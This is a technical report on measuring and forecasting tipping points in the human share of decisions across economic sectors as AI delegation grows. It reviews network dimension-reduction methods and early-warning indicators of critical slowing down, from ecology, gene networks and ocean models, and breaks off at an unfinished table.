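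We can tell the two histories apart by observing what happens when the pressure eases. Suppose capability in the 100-sector example rises to 50 and then falls.

| Capability on the way back | Human share if sectors tipped | Human share if nothing tipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 0 | 70% | 100% |

The curves coincide while AI capability rises and separate as soon as it falls. Capability is unlikely to fall, but the pressure AI puts on a sector can, for instance if a supplier raises its price or a regulator limits which cases AI may decide. A trial that reduces this pressure in a few sectors would be enough to test whether the curves separate, and would be safer than waiting for a national reversal.

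The trial has to last longer than ordinary recovery. If skill returns at 5% a week, a sector that never tipped regains about 73% of its loss in six months but only 18% in the first month, when it could easily be mistaken for one that had tipped. A quick return doesn't rule out tipping either, because intact neighbours can pull a tipped patch back. Similarly, a magnet recovers more easily if the field is reversed before all its domains have flipped. The Robert Half survey of employers who restored jobs after adopting AI shows that some firms can return, but not how many tried and failed.

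### Which sectors count, and for how much

The example used equal weights, but labour share weights sectors by income, which is reasonable for measuring pay and can be badly misleading for measuring control. Suppose the courts had a weight of 0.2% and 99 other sectors shared the rest equally. If the courts lost all human influence, the average would drop by 0.2 points, less than labour share's ordinary variation. The warning would be even harder to detect, because a sector's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its weight. A tenfold rise in the courts' variance would raise the variance of the average by 0.4%, compared with 9% under equal weights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series gives courts and the armed forces no weight.

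Large weights also cause problems. If one sector had 30% of the weight and the other 99 split the rest evenly, that sector would produce 95% of the variance of the average, assuming all sectors fluctuate equally and independently, so the national indicator would mostly measure one industry.

Weights based on control would depend on what each sector can stop or reverse. Courts can overturn decisions made in every other sector, and whoever commands the armed forces can override the courts. People will disagree about these weights because they rest on judgement. Weights based on the network of links between sectors may work well for detecting slowing without reflecting what people most need to keep.

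Any average is the wrong summary for sectors that can't replace one another, because full human control of retail and farming doesn't make up for losing the courts. The lowest human share among the essential sectors is more informative, but audit errors bias it downward. With five equally healthy sectors and a typical audit error of 2 points, the lowest reading will be 2.3 points too low on average. Publishing each essential sector's human share separately avoids both problems. If auditing all 100 sectors in depth is too expensive, auditors should still include the courts and the military, however little those sectors add to national income.

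## Can a network of sectors be reduced to one variable?

One variable can represent a network of sectors if the sectors are in similar states, have similar connections and mostly support one another. Courts, banks and farms probably meet none of these conditions well. The best-known method for finding such a variable is still useful because its derivation shows which conditions a national index of human influence would have to satisfy. Figures without a named source were calculated for this report.

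### From one equation per sector to one equation

Let xᵢ be the state of sector i, such as the share of its work that its staff could still do without AI. Gao, Barzel and Barabási (2016), in *Universal resilience patterns in complex networks*, start from one equation for each part of a network:

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ G(xᵢ, xⱼ).

F describes how a sector changes by itself, and G how it responds to another sector. Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from sector j to sector i. The in-strength of sector i is the sum of the strengths of the links into it, inᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ, and the out-strength of sector j is the sum of the strengths of the links out of it, outⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ. *Accuracy of a one-dimensional reduction of dynamical systems on networks* (Kundu, Kori and Masuda, 2022) separates the approximations used to reduce this system to a single equation.

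1. The total influence on sector i is its in-strength times the average of G over its neighbours. Replace these neighbours with typical ones. A sector with strong outgoing links is a neighbour of many others, so the typical neighbour is an average over all sectors, weighted by out-strength. For any quantity y, this average is L(y) = Σⱼ outⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ outⱼ, and the equation becomes dxᵢ/dt ≈ F(xᵢ) + inᵢ · L(G(xᵢ, x)).
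2. Replace the average influence of the neighbours with the influence of an average neighbour, L(G(xᵢ, x)) ≈ G(xᵢ, X). Here X = L(x) is the effective state, the connection-weighted average of all sectors.
3. Average both sides of the equation with the same weights. The left side becomes dX/dt. On the right, take L(F(x)) ≈ F(X) and L(in · G(x, X)) ≈ L(in) · G(X, X).

The result is

dX/dt = F(X) + B · G(X, X), with B = mean(in × out) / mean(out).

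B summarises the network in one number. The first step assumes that strongly connected sectors are neither more nor less likely than others to be linked to each other, a condition called negligible degree correlation. The other two steps are exact if all sectors are in the same state. When states differ, the average of F generally differs from F of the average. Suppose two equally weighted sectors are at 0.8 and 1.2, and F(x) = x − x³. Their average is 1, where F is zero, so the reduced equation predicts no change. But the average of F over the two sectors is −0.12, so their average state is falling.

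### One curve for many networks

Gao and colleagues tested the reduction on 14 networks from seven ecosystems in which species help each other, such as plants and pollinators. The networks had between 10 and 1,429 species. In simulations, they removed species and weakened links until a second, nearly empty state became possible. The damage required looked unpredictable, since one network reached that point after losing anywhere from 30% to 70% of its species, depending on which ones they removed first. But when they plotted the effective state against B, the results from all the networks fell on one curve, with the threshold at B = 6.97.

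They repeated this with the gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, where the threshold is B = 2. This one is easy to derive. The reduced equation is

dX/dt = −X + B · X²/(1 + X²).

Activity fades at rate 1, and active neighbours restore it. Apart from X = 0, the system is at rest only where B = X + 1/X. This sum is never less than 2, so below B = 2 only the inactive state remains. The network determines B, but the threshold depends only on F and G.

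If each link is equally strong in both directions, B equals the mean strength plus the ratio of the variance to the mean. For the same mean, more uneven networks therefore have a higher B, which makes them harder to collapse in the plant and pollinator model. The most uneven of the 14 networks withstood a 97% reduction in its link strengths, while an even network with the same mean failed at 66%. Unevenness had the opposite effect in the gene networks, where links run one way and the genes that send the most links tend to receive the fewest.

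### A hub and three dependents

Suppose courts have links of strength 1, in both directions, with banks, hospitals and the benefits office, and these three have no links with each other. The courts then have a strength of 3, and the other three sectors have a strength of 1 each. The courts therefore get 3/6, or half, of the weight, instead of the quarter they would get if all four sectors counted equally, and B = (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/6 = 2.

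In *Spectral dimension reduction of complex dynamical networks*, Laurence, Doyon and colleagues (2018) instead make a sector's weight proportional to the sum of its effects on other sectors, each multiplied by the affected sector's weight. The weights are then an eigenvector of the matrix of links with rows and columns swapped, and the largest eigenvalue replaces B. Out-strength gives nearly the same weights in random networks without degree correlation, so the method of Gao and colleagues is a special case of this spectral method. Out-strength is a poor approximation for the star, where the largest eigenvalue is the square root of the number of dependents, here √3 or 1.73, and the courts' weight is 37%.

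To see which number is better, we model each sector with the gene equation, replacing gene activity with capability, and weaken all links together from a strength of 2. The table shows where each method predicts capability will collapse.

| Method | Weight of the courts | B or its equivalent at strength 1 | Link strength at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average with the mean number of links | 25% | 1.5 | 1.33 |
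| Connection-weighted average | 50% | 2 | 1.00 |
| Spectral method | 37% | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| All four equations | – | – | 1.20 |

Someone relying on the connection-weighted average would consider a network with links of strength 1.1 safe, although all four sectors had already lost their capability. The error comes from the first step of the derivation, which replaces each sector's neighbours with typical ones. This amounts to replacing the star with a network in which the courts support themselves with a strength of 1.5 and the dependents support each other with a strength of 1/6, though the star has neither link. The error grows as the hub gains dependents. With 99 of them, B is 50 but the largest eigenvalue is only about 10.

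The error can also go the other way. If the links back to the courts are only a tenth as strong as the links out of them, B is 0.36 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.55. With no links back, both are zero. Courts that review everyone's decisions without depending on anyone could still harm other sectors by failing, but this network has no feedback loop to amplify the loss. A chain of legal review therefore contributes to a collective tipping point only if the reviewers also depend on those they review, for instance for expert witnesses.

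### Accuracy is lowest near the tipping point

Kundu and colleagues tested the connection-weighted reduction on five models, using two networks of 500 nodes without degree correlation. Every node had eight links in the first network, while a few hubs in the second had far more links than the rest. They removed nodes one by one and compared the predicted effective state with the real one. Accuracy depended mainly on how much the nodes' states differed, and all five models gave more accurate results on the first network. In the three models with two stable states, the error was small except near the tipping point, where a warning would have to be reliable.

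The spectral method was more accurate in those three models and less accurate in the other two, which describe epidemics and competing or cooperating species. Neither method located the tipping point well in the double-well model, the closest of the five to the two-state equation at the beginning of this report. This is probably for the same reason as in the example with 0.8 and 1.2. As a network nears its tipping point, weakly connected nodes decline first and the nodes' states spread out.

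In *Collapse of Resilience Patterns in Generalized Lotka-Volterra Dynamics and Beyond*, Tu, Grilli and colleagues (2017) show that negligible degree correlation and positive links are neither sufficient nor necessary for the reduction to work. They studied a standard model of interacting species with random links. What matters there is the number of species S compared with σ/|μ|, where μ is the mean strength of the links and σ their standard deviation. If links are independent of each other, the typical relative error is

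σ² / (μ² · S^1.5).

With 20 sectors and a standard deviation σ equal to the mean μ, the error is 1%. If σ is ten times μ, nearly half the links are negative, assuming strengths follow a bell curve, and the error is over 100% with 20 sectors, 10% with 100 and about 1% with 400. Negative links are therefore acceptable in a large network if the positive ones clearly outweigh them. Very uneven positive links can also cause large errors, and an economy in which a few suppliers serve everyone has such links.

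Reciprocal links add an average error of ρσ²/(Sμ²), where ρ is the correlation between the strengths of the two directions of a link. With 20 sectors (S), a ρ of 0.3 and a standard deviation (σ) five times the mean (μ), the error is 38%. Tu and colleagues also found that the reduced equation can have a stable state when the full network has none, in which case a stable national index would describe a condition that the sectors could never reach.

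### Networks that need two variables or more

Two equations describe the star exactly, one for the hub and one for a typical dependent. If c is the strength of each link, H the state of the hub and P that of a dependent,

dH/dt = F(H) + 3c · G(H, P)

dP/dt = F(P) + c · G(P, H).

Laurence and colleagues extend this to any two-sided network, where links run only between two groups. The eigenvalues of such a network come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, so one variable leaves out the eigenvalue paired with the largest. This explains why Jiang and co-workers had found that two variables predicted the tipping points of 59 plant and pollinator networks better than one. Suppliers of AI and the offices that use it would be a two-sided network if the offices had no links among themselves.

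Even a model with two variables can miss a stable state. *Landscape quantifies the intermediate state and transition dynamics in ecological networks* reports one between full health and collapse in a detailed model of plants and pollinators, but a search through the whole parameter range of the two-variable version did not find it. In a society, such a state might be a lasting division between sectors that people control and sectors that they don't.

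Networks with separate communities can instead tip in stages. Laurence and colleagues simulated two communities of 100 nodes each, with dense links inside each community and very few between them. One community tipped after the other, but the connection-weighted average predicted a single step. The spectral average predicted its own value accurately but gave almost no weight to the sparser community, so it missed that community's collapse. Adding a second average, based on the next eigenvector, recovered both steps.

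The number of variables needed is related to the rank of the matrix of links, which is the number of independent patterns that must be added to reproduce it. In a random network without degree correlation, the expected strength of each link is the in-strength of one node times the out-strength of the other, divided by the total. This is a single pattern, so one variable may be enough. The star and a pair of unconnected communities of this random kind both have rank two. The low-rank hypothesis holds that a few patterns describe most large real networks well. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2024) found support for it in real networks, where the importance of successive patterns usually falls off fast. It is therefore plausible that a few variables could describe a network of 100 sectors, but that might mean five or ten rather than one, and a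 low rank doesn't remove the errors that arise when F and G are curved.

### When three sectors act together

All the links so far connect two sectors, but some support requires three. A caseworker's judgement may survive only if a supervisor reviews it and a court can also hear an appeal. Tiwari, Hens and Kundu (2026), in *Dimension Reduction of Higher-Order Dynamical Networks*, treat networks made up entirely of such three-way links. If kᵢ counts the three-way links of node i, and H is the joint effect of two nodes on a third, the reduced equation is

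dX/dt = F(X) + D · B₃ · H(X, X, X), with B₃ = mean(k²)/mean(k).

D is the strength of a link, and X is now an average weighted by k. *Resilience Beyond Pairwise Networks* (2026), by the same authors, combines two-way and three-way links. Each node is weighted by its total number of links, and the reduced equation has a separate coefficient for each kind of link. The threshold is a curve of critical combinations of the two coefficients, so no single number describes how close the network is to tipping. In both papers, the reduction reproduced the main transitions in three test models and worked best where the nodes were in similar states.

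Three-way links can turn a gradual loss into an abrupt one. Let X be the share of staff who can work without AI. They lose the skill at rate 1, and the others relearn it from skilled people in connected sectors. If one skilled contact is enough,

dX/dt = −X + bX(1 − X),

where b combines the strength of the links with the structure of the network. The skilled share is 1 − 1/b and shrinks smoothly to zero as b falls to 1. If relearning takes two skilled contacts at once, the last term becomes bX²(1 − X). The skilled share then falls only to 50%, which it reaches at b = 4, and collapses from there to zero. Anyone who modelled only two-way links would expect half the staff to keep their skill at b = 2, although the real network would already have lost all of it.

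### Could anyone measure A, F and G for a society?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) write in the review *Network Resilience* that this kind of analysis requires an accurate map of the network and a description of its dynamics. Ecologists can make the map from direct observation. In a network of 11 plants and 38 pollinators from Tenerife, described in *Dimension reduction of dynamics on modular and heterogeneous directed networks*, a link exists if someone saw the pollinator probing the plant for nectar or taking its pollen. Nobody can watch one sector's loss of influence spread to another in the same way, but several existing records contain part of A.

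| Record | Links it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output tables | purchases between industries | power without payment, such as a court's power over a bank |
| Inventories of software | which offices depend on which AI suppliers | how well the staff could manage without them |
| Chains of legal review | who can overturn whose decisions | whether reviewers still form their own judgement |

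These records are in different units, such as dollars and numbers of appeals, so they can't be added together. Only the product of A and G affects the dynamics, so doubling every entry of A has the same effect as doubling G. A table of purchases could therefore show, at best, the relative strength of links. To set the overall scale, someone would have to measure how much one sector's loss of capability harms another.

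An AI outage confined to one sector could provide this measurement, if researchers then followed the sectors connected to it. Measuring F would require trials in which one sector works without AI for a while as the others carry on, and its staff are tested repeatedly to follow the recovery. Even then, the reduction requires F and G to be the same for every sector. Kundu and colleagues mention a later method that lets F and G differ between nodes, but not by too much, and a court and a supermarket lose and regain skills in very different ways.

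A more basic difficulty is that better AI changes F itself in the delegation models described earlier. Gao and colleagues assume that disturbances change the links but not F or G, which is why their threshold stays fixed. If better AI doubled the rate at which capability fades in the gene equation, the threshold would rise from 2 to 4. A society with B = 3 would then tip even though none of its links had changed, and an analyst who compared B with the old threshold would see no danger.

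Some links are also negative. Agencies that recruit from the same small pool of trained people weaken each other when they rebuild their staff, and ministries compete for the same budget. If one of the three links in the star becomes negative in both directions, B is still 2, but the effective state now subtracts that dependent's state from those of the other sectors. If two become negative, B becomes −2, while the largest eigenvalue remains 1.73. An error in the sign of a single link can therefore reverse the sign of B. If the positive and negative links in a network cancel, the denominator of B is zero and the reduction is undefined.

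### Predicting the average state is different from showing the slowing

A variable can predict the state of a network accurately without slowing down. Liu and colleagues distinguish two meanings of resilience, the size of the shock a system can survive and the speed at which it recovers. The ecosystems' threshold of 6.97 concerns the first, because a collapsed state becomes possible there but the healthy state doesn't disappear. According to the reduced equation, the healthy state's recovery rate is about 15 at the threshold and still 4 when B is zero. Critical slowing down would give no warning of this loss of resilience, however well X matched the average abundance. In the gene networks, by contrast, the active state does disappear at B = 2. Its recovery rate is √(1 − 4/B²), which falls from 0.6 at B = 2.5 to 0.22 at B = 2.05 and zero at the threshold.

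*Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) lists the leading eigenvalue of the linearised system and dimension reduction as separate indicators. The two agree exactly if all links are positive, every sector is in the same state and each receives the same total input. A disturbance that affects all sectors equally is then the slowest to decay, and the reduced equation gives its true recovery rate. The spectral weights also match the leading eigenvalue's left eigenvector.

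The star shows what happens otherwise. In this example, disturbances in each sector die away at rate 1 on their own. Each link adds g times the neighbour's deviation to a sector's rate of change if the two sectors support each other, and subtracts it if they compete. The slowest recovery rate is 1 − 1.73g in both cases. By the squared-cosine rule of Patterson and co-authors, each observable keeps the following share of the slowing signal.

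| Observable | Sectors support each other | Sectors compete |
|---|---|---|
| Connection-weighted average | 93% | 7% |
| Plain average | 93% | 7% |
| Hub alone | 50% | 50% |
| One dependent alone | 17% | 17% |

When sectors support each other, both averages are good variables to watch, even though the connection-weighted reduction predicts a recovery rate of zero at g = 0.5, where the true rate is 0.13. Precise weights therefore matter less for detecting slowing than for predicting when the network will tip.

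When the sectors compete, the system recovers most slowly from changes in which the hub gains as the dependents lose. These gains and losses largely cancel in any average. At g = 0.5, the reduced equation predicts that recovery has sped up to a rate of 2, but it has actually slowed to 0.13. If the courts and the other three sectors were competing for the same experienced staff, the gap between them would be the quantity to watch, and a national average could look steadier than ever.

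X could therefore match past levels of human influence well and still give no warning. A test of X also has to include recovery times. *Network-based restoration strategies maximize ecosystem recovery* compares one- and two-variable models with the full ecosystem on settling time as well as average abundance. For a society, researchers would time how long several sectors take to recover from the same shock and check whether X recovers at the speed of the slowest combination of them.

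## Can the sectors that would tip first be found from data alone?

In simulations, methods that use only data can find the parts of a system that would tip first. But they need long records of many parts at once, and some find the right parts only when the system is already close to tipping. None of the records of delegation described so far is detailed enough. Some methods might still work on a smaller scale, such as among offices that keep the same kind of logs. Figures without a named source are calculations for this reference.

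### A group that breaks away from the rest

Suppose the benefits office, insurers and courts depend on each other's trained staff and are approaching a tipping point together, while retail and farming are not involved. In each of the five sectors, the human share of decisions fluctuates because of local events (variance 2, in squared percentage points) and the economy as a whole (variance 1). The first three sectors also share a slow fluctuation, whose variance grows from 1 to 10 as recovery slows.

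| Sector | Standard deviation, early | Standard deviation, late | Correlation with benefits office, early | Correlation with benefits office, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | 2.0 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Insurance | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Courts | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Retail | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Farming | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Chen, Liu and colleagues proposed looking for this pattern in 2012, to warn of diseases that suddenly get worse. They called the leading group a dynamical network biomarker. Its members fluctuate more and correlate more with each other, but less with everything else. The correlation with retail falls in the table even though the economy affects both sectors as much as before, because its effects now make up a smaller part of the benefits office's fluctuations. A single index combines the changes:

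index = standard deviation in the group × correlation within the group / correlation with the rest.

It rises from 3.5 (2.0 × 0.50 / 0.29) to 19 (3.6 × 0.85 / 0.16), while the variance of each leading sector only triples.

The index also magnifies errors because it divides by a small number. With 50 independent readings, the correlation between two unrelated sectors averages 0.11 in absolute value. With ten readings it averages 0.27, so the length of the record affects the index even if nothing else changes.

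A more serious weakness is that the index doesn't measure recovery times, so more frequent outages at a shared AI supplier could produce the same table as slower recovery. Autocorrelation would distinguish the two. The example uses the human share within each sector because shares of one national total would correlate for purely arithmetical reasons.

### Choosing the group after the event

In *Detecting Early Warning Signal of Influenza A Disease*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2018) applied the method to measurements of gene activity in people with influenza. They selected 144 genes as the leading group and identified the seventh time period as the stage just before illness. The known functions of these genes fitted the disease, which supports the choice, but they identified both the genes and the critical period from the same data.

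Choosing the group this way can produce a signal even when nothing has changed. There are more than 75 million ways to pick five sectors out of 100. Suppose all 100 are stable and unrelated. An analyst compares 50 readings from one period with 50 from the next and picks the five sectors whose variance rose most. On average, the variance of those five will have risen by about 80%, or about fourfold if each period has only ten readings.

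*Identifying critical state of complex diseases by single-sample Kullback–Leibler divergence* includes a partial check, using a related measure that peaks 8 hours into an acute lung injury. It repeats the analysis on six reduced datasets, each with one part left out, and the peak stays at 8 hours. The result doesn't depend on any one part of the data, but all six datasets come from the same experiment. A stricter test would fix the group in advance and apply it to new data, which medical researchers can do with their next patients. *Detecting early-warning signals of critical transitions for complex systems* offers the index for systems of any kind, even with few samples, but if a society tips, there may be no second case to test it on.

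### Sectors that stop predicting the others

The leading group also becomes less useful for predicting the rest. One sector "Granger-causes" another if its present value improves a forecast of the other's next value. The strength of this effect is

log(error variance without the first sector / error variance with it).

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition*, prove that this strength, measured from the leading group to the others, goes to zero as a tipping point nears. In the table, slow swings that retail doesn't share grow from 25% to 77% of the benefits office's variance. These swings obscure whatever in the office's record might have helped to forecast retail. The causal network marker is 1 divided by the average strength from the leading group to the rest, so it should rise sharply before the transition.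 A second version replaces Granger causality with transfer entropy, which also picks up nonlinear effects.

They tested both versions on recordings from inside the brains of people with epilepsy. Together, the two markers gave a signal in about 92% of cases, compared with 79% for the older index. Separately they reached only 68% and 74%, worse than the index they were meant to improve on. If two markers with those success rates work independently, at least one succeeds in 1 − 0.32 × 0.26 = 92% of cases, so the advantage may come only from having two chances. These percentages also don't measure how often the markers rise when no seizure follows.

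The problem of choosing the groups afterwards also remains. Bian and colleagues grouped the recording sites by their variance during the onset of the seizure, and acknowledge that any such grouping is subjective. In a society, the marker would also rise if two sectors merely stopped dealing with each other. Its maximum value also depends on the length of the record, because chance alone gives unrelated sectors an average strength of about 1/n with n readings. That maximum would be about 50 with 50 weeks of data and about 100 with 100 weeks.

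### The direction of greatest variation

An analyst can find the leading group by looking at all the sectors' fluctuations together, instead of choosing the group in advance. The covariance matrix lists each sector's variance and how strongly each pair of sectors fluctuates together. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance of the combination of sectors that fluctuates most, and the matching eigenvector gives each sector's weight in that combination. For the five sectors in the table, the largest eigenvalue rises from 9 to 35, and its share of the total variance from 51% to 78%. The three leading sectors have the largest weights, which rise from 0.52 to 0.58 each, while the weights of retail and farming fall from 0.30 to 0.06 each.

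*Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* tests this on three simulated ecosystems, each a grid of 400 connected cells. The largest eigenvalue rose and outgrew the others as a tipping point approached. In a model of harvesting, the cells with the largest weights were in the region that would have recovered most slowly if cut off from the rest. In a control model where average levels rise but nothing can tip, differences between cells grew and gave a false warning, but the largest eigenvalue stayed about the same.

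These tests used windows of 1,000 snapshots. With fewer, chance inflates the largest eigenvalue. If 100 sectors fluctuate independently with a variance of 1, the true value is 1, but two years of weekly readings will give

(1 + √(100/104))² = 3.9.

An analyst might then apply the weights from the latest two years to the two years before. In the earlier data that combination would have a variance of about 1, so its variance would seem to have nearly quadrupled although nothing had changed. The paper reduces the first error by averaging the measured matrix with a simpler one, which is called shrinkage. To avoid the second error, an analyst has to find the weights in one period and look for a rise in a later one.

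The method also assumes that random shocks don't concentrate on one part of the system. Suppose retail receives shocks with a variance of 10 and recovers at a rate of 1, while the courts receive shocks with a variance of 1 and recover at a rate of 0.2. Retail then has a variance of 5 and the courts have 2.5, by the formula s²/2r. The largest eigenvalue would belong to retail, though the courts recover five times more slowly.

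### The direction of slowest recovery

Readings in time order can separate slow recovery from strong shocks. *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts* (Ghadami, Chen and Epureanu, 2020) applies a method that engineers use to study vibrating structures. It measures how each variable correlates with earlier values of a reference variable, at increasing delays. These correlations fade as a real disturbance would. The method then splits them into patterns that each fade at their own rate, and the slowest-fading pattern estimates the slow direction. Variables with large entries in that pattern are the best ones to monitor.

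They tested the method on four simulated species competing in a chain. At the tipping point, the true slow direction is −0.002, 0.734, −0.661 and 0.158 for species 1 to 4. Species 2 and 3 gave clear warnings in most of 100 simulations, and species 1 and 4 did not. The method ranked species 2 first, 3 second and 1 last, using data from well before the collapse. By the squared-cosine rule used earlier, species 2 alone keeps 54% of the slowing signal, but a plain average of all four keeps only 1.3%, because species 2 and 3 have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

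In a larger test, Ghadami and colleagues used the method to choose five of 25 patches of a harvested ecosystem. They compared these five with 200 random sets of five in 400 simulations, half of which approached a collapse. The chosen set distinguished the simulations approaching collapse from the rest better than any of the random sets did. This is stronger evidence than the influenza result, because they chose the patches before testing them.

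However, the ranking is right only if the direction that recovers most slowly now is the one that will later lose stability. Ghadami and colleagues acknowledge that another direction can become the slowest shortly before the transition. In Park and colleagues' delegation model, for example, human capability recovers more slowly than delegation for most of the approach to the tipping point. The method would therefore select capability for monitoring, even though only delegation's recovery slows down.

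With deliberate shocks, shorter records are enough, because the recovery from a large disturbance is directly visible. Accurately estimating correlations between small random fluctuations takes many readings.

### Sentinels for a collapse in stages

If sectors have different thresholds, different sectors become the best ones to watch as the collapse proceeds. In *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023) simulated networks of about 100 nodes, where each node had a low and a high stable state. As the links grew stronger, groups of nodes jumped from low to high at different times. Before each jump, the researchers added up the states of each node's neighbours and picked as "sentinels" the five nodes with the highest totals among those that had not yet jumped.

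The measure of success was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a signal rises at every step towards the transition and about 0 if it has no trend. Averaged over ten networks, variance-based signals from all the nodes scored 0.79 to 0.83. The average standard deviation of the five sentinels scored 0.87. Five nodes picked at random gave no useful warning in the two networks examined most closely, and neither did nodes that had already jumped.

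A loss of human influence would run the other way, from high to low, and in that case the best sentinels are the nodes with the least support from their neighbours. In the earlier example of courts linked to three dependents, these would be the dependents, since each has only one link. After a sector tipped, an analyst would have to drop it from the list and recalculate how much support its neighbours have.

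This requires a map of the network. Without one, MacLaren and colleagues obtained nearly the same results by choosing the nodes with the largest standard deviations. But performance fell substantially when they used only the first ten readings, rather than all 250, to choose the nodes. They also had no equivalent method for collapses from high to low, which is the direction that matters here.

### A measurement that fades at a single rate

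All these methods look for particular sectors or for weighted sums of them. Lohmann and Gottwald start from a more general question, namely which function of all the variables would show the slowing most clearly. Their answer comes from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of possible states drifts and spreads under random shocks. The backward version of the equation takes the present state x and gives the expected value of a measurement g after a time t:

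expected value = g₀φ₀ + g₁φ₁(x)e^(−r₁t) + g₂φ₂(x)e^(−r₂t) + …

Each φ is an eigenfunction of the backward Fokker–Planck operator. If the measurement is one of these eigenfunctions, its expected value decays at a single rate. An ordinary measurement combines several of them, and the coefficients g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on give the amount of each. If it contains little of the slow eigenfunction, the faster ones mask the slow decay.

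φ₀ is constant and represents the long-run average. φ₁ has one value on each side of the boundary between the two stable states. It fades only through rare jumps across the boundary, so it hardly varies while the system stays on one side. Close to the tipping point, φ₂ represents the slowest recovery within the present state, and r₂ is the recovery rate that falls towards zero. That makes φ₂ the natural observable.

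For small disturbances, φ₂ is a sum of the variables weighted by the left eigenvector. In the first benefits office example, φ₂ is skill alone, which fades at 0.1 per week, whereas an unusual backlog fades at a mixture of two rates. In the predator model of Boerlijst and his co-authors, φ₂ is 0.80 times the number of juveniles minus the number of predators, a combination few wildlife managers would think to plot. For larger disturbances, φ₂ can be curved. It often changes faster on the side facing the boundary, so it gives extra weight to excursions in that direction.

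### Estimating it with a random walk

Nobody has the Fokker–Planck equation of a real economy, so Lohmann and Gottwald estimate φ₂ from data with an algorithm called a diffusion map. Each reading is a point whose coordinates are the values of all variables at that moment, scaled to equal variance. The similarity of two points is

e^(−distance²/ε²),

where ε sets how close two states have to be to count as neighbours. With ε = 1, the similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3. Dividing each point's similarities by their total, after a correction for crowded regions, turns them into probabilities for a random walk from one past state to another. If the points form a long, thin cloud, the walk soon covers its width but takes many steps to cover its length. The pattern that takes longest to even out is therefore position along the cloud, and this is the estimate of φ₂.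 It can follow a bend, which a weighted sum can't.

The algorithm ignores the order of the readings, which helps when some are missing, but it then has to infer slow recovery from the shape of the cloud of readings. This inference is exact for a system that behaves like a ball rolling in a landscape under even shocks, and only approximate for one that tends to circulate. A few odd readings can dominate the result because the walk takes a long time to reach them. Lohmann and Gottwald removed the worst outliers and chose how many to remove by trial and error.

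The choice of observable also affects how accurately we can estimate when a system will tip. In a two-variable model, the tipping time was estimated by extrapolating the fall in the recovery rate. The estimate from one of the variables was far too late, and the difference between the two variables gave no usable estimate. The constructed observable gave the most accurate estimate, even with data from far before the tipping point.

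### Eighty-three variables in a simulated ocean

Their main test used a model of the global ocean with almost a million variables, in which meltwater can shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation. They summarised the model in 83 variables, including temperature, salinity and density in different basins and the strength of the main currents. They ran four simulations of 33,000 years each, keeping the amount of meltwater constant within each simulation but increasing it from one to the next. The first simulation was far from the tipping point and the last was close to it. The table shows how much the variance of four observables grew between the first and last simulations.

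| Observable | Growth in variance |
|---|---|
| Best single variable (salinity of the deep North Atlantic) | 12.2-fold |
| Curved function of two variables | 12.6-fold |
| Weighted sum of the two best variables | 14.2-fold |
| Constructed pattern | 21.1-fold |

The pattern is the difference between the ocean's average state over the 5% of readings with the highest estimated values of φ₂ and its average state over the 5% with the lowest. The variance is then calculated from how strongly this pattern is present at each moment. One of the 83 variables alone would also have been a good warning, but someone would first have had to know which one to choose.

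In the first three simulations, the slowest pattern was a cooling that started in the Southern Ocean and had nothing to do with the collapse. The constructed pattern rose to second place in the third simulation and became the slowest only in the fourth and last, when meltwater was roughly 93% of the way from its level in the first simulation to the tipping point. Lohmann and Gottwald warn that by then a chance collapse may already be fairly likely.

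An analyst working earlier would have monitored the wrong pattern. They could have become suspicious because its variability didn't keep rising as the meltwater increased. Lohmann and Gottwald recommend checking for such a rise against a reference period. But if the driving condition changes faster than the system recovers, as AI capability might, the right pattern may not appear before the tipping point.

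### What the boundary looks like

As in the two-variable ocean model, the best measurements to watch are those that differ clearly between the present state and the edge state, the unstable state on the boundary between two outcomes. Knowing what the edge state looks like can therefore reveal the right pattern sooner than fluctuations can. The chance that random shocks push a system to the edge state falls exponentially with the height of the barrier between it and the present state, and that barrier gets lower as a tipping point nears.

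Lohmann and colleagues compared the edge state of the same ocean model with its working and collapsed states. The deep Atlantic was colder and fresher in the edge state than in either of the others. Before the collapse, the standard deviation at least doubled only for temperature and salinity in the deep northern and tropical Atlantic, and for salinity in a neighbouring layer of the North Atlantic. The strength of the overturning circulation, which is what people worry about, fluctuated slightly less, and this was the largest fall among the 83 variables.

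Another experiment suggests why. It ran 50 simulations side by side, repeatedly copying those in which the circulation had weakened most and dropping the others. If a collapse begins with a weakening, this should have led to one, but the circulation always recovered. In a much simpler ocean model, the most likely route to collapse even begins with a stronger circulation. A decline in the quantity being monitored can therefore be a poor guide to whether a system is heading towards collapse.

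Researchers need a model to find an edge state, because a real system doesn't stay there long enough for anyone to observe it. The delegation models allow a rough comparison between using this state and using fluctuations to decide what to watch. In the version where somebody always tries the AI and skill is slow to rebuild, the slow direction far from the tipping point is almost entirely skill, so someone analyzing fluctuations would watch skill alone. But the step from the stable state to the boundary state contains equal amounts of lost skill and added delegation, at every distance from the tipping point. Someone who knew the boundary state would therefore watch both from the start.

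This advantage depends on the model being right, and the competing delegation models have different boundary states. The measurements the model suggests may also be impractical. Lohmann and colleagues point out that nobody has monitored the deep Atlantic well, and that it changes so slowly that estimating its variability reliably requires a very long record.

### What each method would need

The simulations had far more data than any society is likely to collect. The last column of the table assumes one reading a week.

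| Method | Data in the test | Other requirements | Length if weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
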